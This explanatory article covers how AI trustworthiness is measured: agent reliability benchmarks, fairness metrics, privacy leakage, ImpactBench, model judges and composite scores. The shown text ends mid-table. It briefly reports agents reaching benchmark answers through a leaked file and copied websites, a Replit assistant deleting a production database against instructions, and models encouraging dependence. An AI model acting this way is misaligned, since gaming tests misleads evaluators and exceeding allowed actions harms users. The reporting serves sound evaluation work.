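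Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail at random with 20% probability, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers chose their metrics before running the experiments so that their suspicion that progress was slow could not influence the choice.

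Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while reliability improved a little on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. According to Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors.

The best-known figures for the gap come from the first version. Kahn's (2026) Fortune article, *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, reported that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general benchmark and one-seventh as fast on the customer service one. He seems to have swapped the two benchmarks, because the paper finds the slower progress on GAIA, the general benchmark. causaLens' company blog post *What makes AI Agents Reliable?* also gives the sevenfold gap for GAIA, with accuracy rising by about 0.21 a year and reliability by 0.03.

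A ratio like this is less informative than it looks, because scores can rise further on one scale than on the other. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and the 15 agents already score between 0.84 and 0.99 on it, so that part could barely rise however much the agents improved.

The individual metrics are better evidence of a problem. The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds in 80.0% of its attempts, but its discrimination score is 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, so its confidence barely helps identify which tasks it got wrong. Calibration has improved in recent models, so an agent may estimate its overall success rate well and still give no useful warning on a particular task. Agents recover well from tool failures, but some do much worse when a user rewords the request.

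### Is the score separate from accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that better accuracy would not automatically mean better reliability, but they succeeded only in part. The tracker's predictability score is identical to the Brier metric for all 15 agents, and Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores mostly follow accuracy across different models. The rank correlation between the agents' accuracy and their predictability, calculated from the tracker's figures, is likewise high, at about 0.90.

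Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy when accuracy is very high or very low. An agent that succeeds in 95% of its runs scores at least (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81, however its failures are distributed, while an agent that succeeds half the time can score anything from 0 to 1. Part of the modest rise in reliability may therefore just result from the rise in accuracy, which makes the lack of progress on GAIA more striking.

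The researchers argue that agents need a reliability score separate from accuracy because, of two equally accurate agents, one may fail on a known set of tasks while the other fails unpredictably. An agent that is always right would also be perfectly consistent and would not need a separate score, but they say agents are far from that point. In their blog post, they estimate that unpredictable errors would stop mattering for unsupervised high-stakes work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. This estimate is a judgement that their experiments do not test.

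The study has other limits. Its two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, and none of the tests involved an attacker. τ-bench had 26 tasks, so each is worth almost four percentage points. The researchers used one set of supporting software per benchmark, and another might give different results. They used a language model to judge safety, and it makes mistakes. They also set the models' temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero where they could, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than the scores suggest.

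Flaws in the benchmarks can distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. Calibration improved when the team dropped the faulty airline tasks. The team also found that agents could reach the GAIA answers through a file in their working directory, and had often gone straight to websites with copies of the answers. The final results come from a version that blocks both routes.

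### What an average success rate hides

Rabanser and colleagues describe two file-management agents that each complete 80% of their tasks, so an accuracy test gives them the same score. The first agent fails by putting files in the wrong folder, while the second has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. A benchmark would also count one failed task for a real incident in July 2025, when a coding assistant from Replit deleted a customer's entire production database despite explicit instructions not to make such changes.

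*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends that benchmarks report the worst outcomes and their severity as well as averages. It uses the engineering definition of reliability, which, like the ISO/IEC definition for systems, requires a stated period and stated conditions. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions, and evidence from the exact system in use, because earlier evidence may no longer apply after a change to the prompt, the model or a tool. The paper also recommends counting a system as successful when it detects that it lacks support for an answer and hands the case to a person, which would be a failure under an ordinary accuracy score.

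Rabanser and colleagues accept this definition in principle but doubt that anyone can apply it to general-purpose agents yet. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, which makes it unclear what counts as a failure. It may also encounter websites and requests that no designer listed in advance. They offer their metrics as an interim measure. For a narrow use, such as X-ray software in one hospital, the stricter definition looks achievable, and the hospital should prefer it because it makes clear what the evidence covers.

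Average scores can also hide how systems perform together. Kahn describes a study of three medical tools used in a chain: one read mammograms with 90% accuracy, one transcribed examinations with 85%, and one made diagnoses with 97%. Together they scored 74%, which is the product of the three figures (0.90 × 0.85 × 0.97). Multiplying is valid only if the tools' errors are independent and any single error makes the final result wrong. Pan and colleagues warn against it for agents built on the same model, because they tend to fail together.

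### Right every time

A stricter test is whether a system is right on every attempt. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied such a test to 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are much newer than those in the Princeton study. Its 544 questions are easy for people. One, for example, involves counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

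The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Their estimated chance of answering all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 right answers out of 16, averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models fell from 69% to 19%.

Even an occasional wrong answer lowers the estimate sharply. If a model gets a question right in five of its six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six runs, and only five of them exclude the run with the wrong answer. The question therefore scores one-third, and the family's score is the product of its four questions' scores.

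Much of the drop is arithmetic. A model that was right 97.8% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get 16 answers right in a row only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries but still scored 92.4% on the strict measure, because its errors cluster on a few questions. It would get 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries, and 97.5% right all four times. Its results therefore rarely change between tries, and almost all of its errors are on questions that it gets wrong every time.

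Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions it got right in some runs and wrong in others. The 86% therefore measures both correctness and consistency. When a model fails a question in all six runs, the Princeton formula gives it full marks for consistency, while Kelly and colleagues give it zero. Kelly and colleagues' rule is closer to what a user needs, but the Princeton formula is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a weakness is steady or erratic.

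The 86% does not estimate reliability in everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier group had got wrong, although 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting the questions. Human raters got 91% right when they answered one question from each family once, but they did not take the 16-answer test, so the strict scores have no human equivalent. The researchers also count refusals as failures. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 63.0% under that rule and would have scored 67.4% if refusals and a few other non-answers had counted as correct.

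### Consistently wrong

The least accurate agent on Princeton's tracker succeeds in 16.7% of its attempts. Its outcome consistency is 0.80, the fifth highest of the 15 agents, because it repeatedly fails the same tasks. A buyer who looked only at consistency would rank it above most of the more accurate agents.

A chatbot that New York City launched for business owners shows another gap in the metric. According to Rabanser and colleagues, it gave ten journalists different wrong answers to the same question. They suggest that testing outcome consistency would have exposed the problem, but their formula uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. Because all ten answers were wrong, the chatbot would have scored a perfect 1 for consistency on that question. Testers would have to compare the content of the answers to notice the variation.

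Consistent failure is easier to work around than erratic failure. If an agent always fails at the same kind of task, a company can give those tasks to people and leave the rest to the agent. But the company first has to identify those tasks, and the agent's confidence is no help if it predicts failure no better than chance.

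## Measuring fairness, privacy, harm and other ethical qualities

It is harder to test whether a company treats its customers fairly than whether an agent completed a refund correctly, because there is no answer key for fairness and people disagree about what fair treatment is. Researchers have usable metrics for some ethical qualities, mainly fairness, privacy and the avoidance of harmful output. For others, such as accountability, they mostly grade documents and procedures. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 34 papers on evaluating trustworthy AI and found that automated methods were most advanced for fairness. Methods that covered several qualities at once were mostly untested concepts or questionnaires, and the criteria were inconsistent even between similar industries.

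### Three measures of fairness

Most fairness measures compare a system's results for two groups. Suppose a system flags people it considers likely to miss a payment or commit an offence. A true positive (TP) is someone it flags correctly, and a false positive (FP) is someone it flags wrongly. A true negative (TN) is someone it correctly does not flag, and a false negative (FN) is someone it should have flagged but didn't.

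| Measure | Formula | Fair if |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | One group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's selection rate | The ratio is close to 1 |
| Equal error rates | False-positive rate (FPR) = FP ÷ (FP + TN); false-negative rate (FNR) = FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Each rate is the same in every group |
| Equal predictive value | Positive predictive value (PPV) = TP ÷ (TP + FP) | PPV is the same in every group |

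PPV is another name for precision.

The selection-rate ratio is the easiest to calculate because it requires only a count of selections. The other measures require each person's true outcome, which organisations often lack. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. The bank's four-point gap between women and men who repaid has the same limitation because it compares error rates.

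### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for the selection-rate ratio comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer interviews 40% of male applicants and 28% of female applicants, the ratio is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70, which is below 0.80. The employer may still be acting lawfully if it can show that its procedure is related to the job.

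The result depends on whether the ratio compares selections or rejections. The same employer rejects 60% of men and 72% of women, and 60 ÷ 72 is 0.83, so it would pass a four-fifths test based on rejections. The ratio is also unstable when there are few applicants. If an employer has ten applicants from each group and picks four from one and three from the other, the ratio is 0.75, and picking one more from the second group would raise it to 1.

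The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In its opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the guidelines are unconstitutional. The office argued that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, which pushes employers to consider race to protect themselves. It acknowledged that the guidelines were still in effect.

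The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, but the EEOC had not issued a final rule when the article appeared. The EEOC says in its summary that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

Rescission would not abolish liability for unequal effects, known as disparate impact. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991, so *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), an article in the Daily Report, advises employers to keep monitoring their results. But claims would be much harder to win under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, which requires an employer to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. The law firm Ogletree notes that data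 can also be evidence of intentional discrimination, so selection statistics could still be useful in those cases.

The 0.8 threshold has spread beyond US employment law. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026), a technical report from a European standards body, describes a ratio below 0.8 as a common sign of possible bias in data for AI. The threshold comes from a legal convention about hiring, which is weak grounds for using it in lending or medicine.

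### Why the measures conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. It compared false-positive rates and found that, among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, the software had rated 44.9% of Black defendants as higher risk, but only 23.5% of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, compared predictive values instead and replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Both organisations' figures were broadly right.

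Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such a conflict is usually unavoidable. Let p be the base rate, which is the share of a group who really would reoffend. Correct flags then make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two expressions gives the wrong flags as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p, the share who would not reoffend, gives the false-positive rate:

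FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, only p can differ on the right-hand side. A difference in base rates therefore forces a difference in false-positive rates, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correct flags | 400 | 240 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 60 |
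| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False-negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 60 of 700 (8.6%) |

An innocent person in Group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in Group B. The designers could raise Group B's false-positive rate to 20% by wrongly flagging 140 people instead of 60, but the predictive value for Group B would fall to 63%. If staying unflagged counts as being selected, the system also fails the four-fifths test, because 50% of Group A and 70% of Group B stay unflagged, a ratio of 0.71.

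Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give a probability rather than a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people with a score of 30% reoffend. The people who reoffend should have the same average score in both groups, and so should the people who don't. No system can meet all three conditions unless its predictions are perfect or the groups have equal base rates. A system can approximately meet them only when one of those exceptions approximately holds.

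### Which measure should give way?

One view is that calibration should take priority, since a judge who reads "30% risk" needs it to mean the same for every defendant. Brian Hedden (2021) defends this view in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* with a thought experiment. Suppose that everyone in two rooms holds a coin, and a predictor knows the exact bias of each one. In the first room, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10%. In the second, the figures are 60% and 40%. The predictor predicts heads for every coin that favours heads, so it wrongly predicts heads for 10% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40% in the second. Its predictive values also differ, at 90% and 60%. Yet it does not seem to have treated anyone unfairly, because it used perfect information about each coin and ignored the rooms. Hedden concludes that, of the usual statistical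 criteria, only calibration within groups could be a requirement of fairness.

Defenders of equal error rates reply that people suffer from what an institution does to them rather than from what it believes. Deborah Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that predictive value concerns belief, whereas the balance between false positives and false negatives shows how a decision-maker weighs the harm of wrongly burdening people against the harm of wrongly sparing them. If that balance differs between groups, there is reason to suspect unfairness, though not proof of it. For systems that hand out something desirable, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the weaker requirement that people who deserve it have the same chance of getting it in every group. The bank uses this kind of definition.

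Another objection is that the base rates may be wrong. Courts record arrests and convictions, not offences. If the police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its recorded base rate will be too high, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating how often people there commit crimes. The coin example leaves out this problem because the predictor knows each coin's true bias.

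Better predictions would also reduce the conflict. If PPV rose to 95% and the false-negative rate fell to 5% in both groups, the false-positive rates in the example would be 5% and 2.1%, and the gap would shrink from 11.4 percentage points to 2.9.

None of these arguments settles which measure is best for every use, and the choice should probably depend on what happens to the people the system flags. When a flag leads to detention, a false positive can deprive an innocent person of their freedom, so differences in the false positive rate deserve priority. When a flag leads to an offer of help, the people the system misses lose out. A standard could require developers to choose the measure before testing and to publish the others alongside it, with the base rates. Otherwise a vendor could run every test and advertise the most flattering result.

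### Privacy leaks

Testers usually measure a model's privacy by counting successful attacks. For example, they might send a model 1,000 prompts designed to draw out phone numbers from its training data, get 12 real numbers, and report a leakage rate of 1.2%. The rate depends heavily on how hard the testers tried. It also doesn't show whether the 12 numbers belong to 12 people or to one, so it is useful to count the people affected as well.

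In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether someone's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance if all the data came from an HIV clinic. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this privacy risk. An attack that identifies ten of 1,000 patients with certainty and guesses about everyone else is right only about half the time, but still exposes ten people. Carlini and colleagues (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore recommend reporting how many members an attack finds at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

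A common measure of privacy for a dataset that an organisation wants to share is k-anonymity. The tester groups records by details that an outsider might know, such as age and postcode, and k is the size of the smallest group. ETSI calculates the risk of re-identification as 1/k, so a limit of 5% would require at least 20 people in every group.

The formula can badly understate what an attacker learns. In one of ETSI's worked examples, the smallest groups contain two people, and ETSI puts the chance of identifying a person's medical condition at 50%. But both people in one of those groups have flu, so an attacker who knows that someone is in that group can be certain that person has flu.

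### ETSI's 18 data-quality metrics

This privacy measure is one of 18 metrics that ETSI published for judging whether data is good enough for its intended use, including training AI. Markovic (2026), in *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*, sorts them into basic quality, usability, fairness and privacy. The working group that developed them also built an open-source tool that scores any dataset. ETSI tried the metrics on two public datasets, including a sample of 32,561 people from the 1994 US census that machine learning researchers have long used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year.

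| Metric | Result on the census data | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% | Share of cells that contain a value |
| Uniqueness | 99.93% | 24 pairs of identical records |
| Consistency | 100% | Two rules, one of which is that people who never married can't be husbands or wives |
| Label quality | 100% | Income labels of the 153 people with capital gains above $50,000 |
| Coverage | 100% | All five racial categories in the census appear |
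| Representation bias | 0.36 | Share of women with high incomes (10.9%) ÷ share of men (30.6%) |
| Anonymity | k = 1, a 100% risk | Smallest group by age, race, sex and country |
| Confidentiality | 0% | Sensitive fields are in plain text |

The poor privacy results show that almost complete and consistent data can still expose people. Several of the perfect scores mean less than they seem to. The label check included less than 0.5% of the records, and the coverage score would be 100% even if the data contained just one person from each racial category.

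The fairness figure has a validity problem. The ratio of 0.36 is far below 0.8, but it compares incomes, and women in the United States earned less than men in 1994, so even perfectly accurate data could give a low ratio. The name "representation bias" implies that the figure measures whether the data includes enough women. Women make up only 33% of the records, but the ratio would be the same if they made up half. A developer who trained a lending model on this data should know about both the income gap and the low share of women, which would need different remedies.

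The other dataset contains 20,631 readings from simulated NASA jet engines. It had no missing values, and one sensor's readings were very stable. This is weak evidence of how the metrics would perform on messy factory data, because simulated sensors don't break, and ETSI also had to simulate the network delays for its timeliness score. Three sensors never changed, so the redundancy metric correctly marked them as useless.

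ETSI acknowledges that many of the metrics require information from outside the dataset. For example, checking whether the people in the census data reported their incomes correctly requires something like their tax records. The document is an informative report, not a binding standard, and ETSI recommends turning its definitions into a formal specification with standard test methods.

### Grades for procedures

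ETSI used a checklist to score the engine data's traceability. The documentation described the simulation model, the input variables and the types of failure, but was unclear about some units of measurement, so it scored three out of four, or 75%. Assessors often grade transparency, accountability and human oversight with checklists too, because these qualities consist largely of what an organisation does around its system.

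IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, uses levels from 0 to 5 instead. Winfield and colleagues (2021), who helped to write it, describe the approach in *IEEE P7001*. Each group of people gets its own scale, because a user, a bystander, a safety certifier, an accident investigator and a lawyer or other expert adviser need different information. For users, the levels are roughly as follows:

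| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 0 | No transparency |
| 1 | Written information on how the system works and what it will do in typical situations |
| 2 | Interactive training material |
| 3 | An explanation, on request, of what the system has just done |
| 4 | An answer, on request, to what it would do in a given situation |
| 5 | Continuous explanation adapted to the user's needs |

An assessor can check most of these levels by looking for the feature, so two assessors should usually agree. But a care robot that gives an explanation on request may reach level 3 even if its owner can't understand it. To measure understanding, testers would have to ask owners to predict what the robot will do next and see whether the explanations improve their predictions.

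Human oversight has the same problem, because doctors who must approve every AI recommendation may simply approve them all. If a hospital plants 50 wrong recommendations in a simulation and its doctors catch 15, the oversight has a measured detection rate of 30%, however good the written policy is. For an appeals process, the equivalent evidence would include how many wrongly refused applicants appeal and how many of those appeals succeed.

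Procedural grades are still useful because a missing procedure is strong evidence of a problem. If a company keeps no logs, for example, nobody can reconstruct an accident. But having a procedure is much weaker evidence that there is no problem, especially when the organisation grades itself. McCormack and Bendechache found that the most commonly used industry tools were self-assessment questionnaires, which take a long time to complete and can require information about outside data that the company doesn't have.

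### Harmful output as a rate

To measure harmful output, testers send a model a fixed set of prompts and calculate the share that produce answers they judge harmful. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, converts this kind of rate into a grade. When testers try to defeat the model's safeguards, they usually call the result an attack success rate.

The risk of a successful attack grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A rate of 1% per attempt could therefore be reassuring for ordinary users but still mean a serious risk from determined attackers.

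A model that refused every request would have a harmful-output rate of zero but would be useless. Testers can catch this by also measuring how often a model refuses harmless requests, or how often it does something helpful.

### ImpactBench

ImpactBench, which the MIT Media Lab and several partners launched in October 2026, measures both harmful and helpful behaviour over whole conversations. The lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes 809 metrics, 460 for behaviour to promote and 349 for behaviour to avoid. One covers recommending professional mental health support, and another covers making value judgements on the user's behalf. The metrics come from experts' submissions and existing benchmarks.

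For each metric, a language model writes three situations and adapts each one for a teenager and an adult. A second model expands them into detailed scenarios. Another model then plays a user who secretly tries to draw out the bad behaviour and raises certain points at set moments, so that every model under test faces similar pressure. A judge model reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred. Ten models each went through six scenarios for each of the 809 metrics, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

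The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. Selected results show where they did badly:

| Area | Showed good behaviour | Avoided bad behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and skill development | 45.9% | 16.3% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |

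The low health score is largely due to models diagnosing users or recommending medication without a clinician's involvement. In emotional conversations, models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that the best and worst models differed by about 16 percentage points on helpful behaviour and nearly 39 points on avoiding harm, so a helpfulness score alone would not have shown much of this variation.

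Some failures appeared only after several turns. One model began by asking a student for ideas and ended by writing the complete essay. The user's age made little difference overall, but models treated teenagers worse in some respects. Models were 20 points less likely to give teenagers emotional support without using language that builds dependence, such as a promise to always be there.

The simulated users were trying to make the models fail, so these percentages don't estimate how often models misbehave in everyday use. They also don't measure what happens to people afterwards. MIT Media Lab describes the metrics as stand-ins for real outcomes and notes that passing a test of support for users' agency doesn't show that users become more autonomous. Several definitions are still under review.

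The project publishes the transcripts and declines to name a best model, but it depends on language models at nearly every stage. Its technical documentation, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, describes a pipeline in which software can generate the metrics, the scenarios, the user's side of the conversation and the verdict, although researchers reviewed every metric in the published set. The credibility of the results therefore depends a good deal on the judge model.

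### Human raters and model judges

The usual way to check a judge is to compare it with people, but people also disagree with each other. Raw agreement can be misleading when one label is very common. Suppose two raters each call 90% of a chatbot's answers harmless and agree on 90% of them. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here gives (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

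ImpactBench's outside panel of experts provided 297 ratings, and the majority opinion matched the model judge in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. The experts agreed much less with each other, scoring between 0.121 and 0.538 depending on the metric, on a similar scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When experts agree that little, matching their majority is weak evidence that the judge is right. The judge was not fully consistent either, giving the same verdict all three times in only 82.5% of repeated assessments.

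Other studies find that model judges are good at some tasks and poor at others. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compared ratings from 11 language models with human ratings across 20 datasets. The models' reliability varied with the quality being judged, the expertise of the human raters, and whether a person or a model had written the text. A model that judges grammar reliably may therefore be unsuitable for judging whether a text is cruel.

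*Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of 54 model judges, argues that correlation with human scores is not enough to validate a judge. A judge that always gave one point more than a human would correlate perfectly with the human's scores but never match them. If the pass mark were 4 out of 5, it would pass every answer the human had scored 3. Agreement also depends on the grading scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), models agreed with people most on average when they scored from 0 to 5 and least when they scored from 0 to 10, though the best scale varied between benchmarks.

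Asking which of two answers is better may be more reliable than scoring each against a written guide. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* reports that comparisons recovered the intended order of quality with a rank correlation of 0.908, against 0.150 for scoring with guides. Snorkel sells evaluation services, so independent replication would be useful. Comparisons can't replace scores entirely, because the better of two answers may still be dangerous.

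Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading estimate when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The reported rate will be 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged answers will be harmless. If the developer then halves the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 5.85%. Testers who know the judge's two error rates can correct for them by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the reported rate, then dividing the result by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate. Here, (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02, the true rate.

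That correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers, and if someone has established which answers really are harmful. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, say that there is no standard procedure for deciding when a model may replace human raters. They propose a statistical test that leaves out each human rater in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining raters about as well as that person did. This is a sensible test of whether the model can replace those particular raters, but if they all miss the same kind of harm, a model that also misses it will still pass.

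### Whose values are in the scoring guide?

Ratings of harm depend on who the raters are and what instructions they have. If eight out of ten raters find a joke harmless and the two who object belong to the group it mocks, a majority vote records the joke as harmless. Reporting results for each group of raters would preserve the objection, but it would not settle whose view should count. McCormack and Bendechache note that AI and legal experts differ from laypeople on what is fair. One method in their review extracts ethical rules from social media for people to check, which widens participation but gives the most influence to those who post most.

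ImpactBench began with a workshop of 80 experts from more than 40 institutions and accepts proposals from people without technical training. It draws on a wider range of people than most benchmarks do, but someone still has to label each behaviour as good or bad. In one conversation, a user pressed a model for a definite answer about a job offer, and the model told them to turn it down. MIT Media Lab presents this as a failure because the user's own reasoning was at stake. But a user who had already thought about the offer for weeks might have found the answer helpful and another list of considerations patronising.

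The health metrics involve a similar choice. Counting an unsupervised diagnosis as a harm makes sense if the patient could see a doctor that afternoon. But if the nearest clinic is a day's journey away, the same diagnosis might be the best advice available, and a health service there could reasonably score it differently.

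## Combining unlike measurements into one score

Accuracy, error gaps, leakage rates and checklist grades come in different units, so combining them into a single score requires rules for converting and merging them. Statisticians who rank countries by innovation or sustainability have the same problem. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission, 2008), a standard guide to it, covers four steps that a trustworthiness score also needs: normalising the indicators, weighting them, aggregating them by a formula, and testing how much the result depends on those choices.

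An invented example shows what each operation does. A lender is choosing between two credit-scoring systems, A and B (unrelated to the housing office's two systems). Each has four scores between 0 and 1, and higher is better.

| Quality | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Fairness | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Calibration | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A does better on three of the four qualities, but B is much fairer.

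### Putting indicators on a common scale

Min-max normalisation scales each indicator to the range that testers observed among the systems they compared:

normalised score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

The best system on each indicator gets 1 and the worst gets 0. When lower is better, as with an error rate, the tester subtracts the result from 1. If the lender applies the formula to A and B alone, A gets 1 for performance, robustness and calibration and 0 for fairness, while B gets the reverse. A therefore averages 0.75 and B averages 0.25. A difference of 0.05 in calibration counts as much as a difference of 0.25 in fairness, because each is the full range observed on its indicator.

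Suppose the lender then tests a third system, C, which scores 0.60 for fairness and 0.20 for everything else. The lender would not choose C, but including it widens the range on three of the indicators, so B's scores on them are no longer zero. B's average rises to 0.895 while A's stays at 0.75, so B now ranks above A even though neither system has changed.

A model's published trustworthiness score can depend on which other models it is compared with. Steinle reports an average of 80.6% for GPT-4 on TrustLLM, but the plain average of the six scores he lists for it is 69.5%. The higher figure comes only from rescaling each quality's scores to their range across the 21 models compared. Adding or removing another model could therefore change GPT-4's average even if its own results stayed the same.

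The lender can instead fix the ends of the scale in advance. It might base its fairness score on the gap between two groups' rates of wrongful refusal, giving 1 for no gap and 0 for a gap of 20 percentage points or more. A's score of 0.50 then means a gap of 10 points, and B's score of 0.75 means a gap of 5. These scores stay the same whichever other systems are in the test, so the lender can compare them across vendors and years.

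Fixed anchors are more stable than observed ranges, but the choice of anchors still affects the result. If the lender assigned a score of zero to a gap of 40 points, A's fairness score would rise to 0.75 and B's to 0.875. A's lead in the plain average would grow from about 0.01 to 0.04, again without any change in the systems. Whoever sets the anchors is deciding how bad a 10-point gap is, and should have to justify that decision.

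The OECD handbook lists several other methods. Ranking the systems is simple and limits the effect of extreme values, but it discards how far apart their results are. Standardising, which counts how many standard deviations a result lies from the average, gives extreme results more influence. Testers can also divide each result by that of a reference system, which works as long as everyone uses the same one. Sorting results into bands, such as the top 5%, can put nearly identical systems in different bands.

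### Where weights come from

In an average, a weight works more like an exchange rate, although most people take it to mean importance. If fairness and performance each have a weight of 25%, the lender accepts a loss of 0.01 in fairness for a gain of 0.01 in performance. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever method produces them.

| Source of weights | How it works | Main weakness |
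|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Every indicator gets the same weight | Can hide the lack of any reason for the weights |
| Expert points | Experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators | Becomes unreliable beyond 10 to 12 indicators |
| Paired comparisons | Experts judge how much more one indicator matters than another | Takes many comparisons and depends on the choice of experts |
| Stated preferences | Analysts ask people to choose between combinations of results and infer the weights | Needs a large sample and depends on how the questions are put |
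| Statistics | Analysts derive weights from the correlations between indicators | Correlation may have nothing to do with importance |
| Benefit of the doubt | Each candidate gets the weights that flatter it most | Several candidates can tie for first place |

Equal weights don't avoid the issue. If the lender runs three robustness tests and one fairness test and weights all four equally, robustness makes up 75% of the score. Averaging indicators that measure nearly the same thing, such as accuracy and the Brier score, also counts that thing twice. But the OECD warns against automatically reducing the weights of correlated indicators, since they may still measure different things that matter.

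Experts can at least explain their choices, and the OECD used an expert group to advise on the weights for its fiscal advocacy index. But experts sometimes assign points based on urgency instead of importance. They may give privacy extra points because they think companies have neglected it, and those points will be out of date once companies improve.

Statistically derived weights are poorly suited to measuring trustworthiness. Factor analysis and similar methods give more weight to indicators that correlate with one another. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so these methods would tend to count capability again and reduce the weight of any quality that varies independently of it, even though that quality may be the one a buyer most needs to know about.

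*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) tries to reduce the subjectivity by replacing hand-set weights with a network. The nodes are the European expert group's seven requirements, their sub-topics and the parts of the AI system, and the links show which depends on which. The paper applies PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders devised to rank web pages, to this network. Each node repeatedly passes its score along its outgoing links, so a node scores highly if other high-scoring nodes link to it. A variant, TrustRank, spreads trust outwards from a few nodes that people have chosen as trustworthy.

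The arithmetic is objective once the network exists, but someone still has to use judgement to draw the links and pick the trusted nodes. Both algorithms also rescale the scores to add up to 1. They can therefore show how trust is distributed among the parts of a system, but the total will be 1 whether the system is good or bad.

### Averages, minimums and floors

After choosing the weights, the lender needs a formula to combine the scores. The table shows what the main formulas give for A and B with equal weights. In the formulas, x is a score and w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1.

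| Rule | Formula | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
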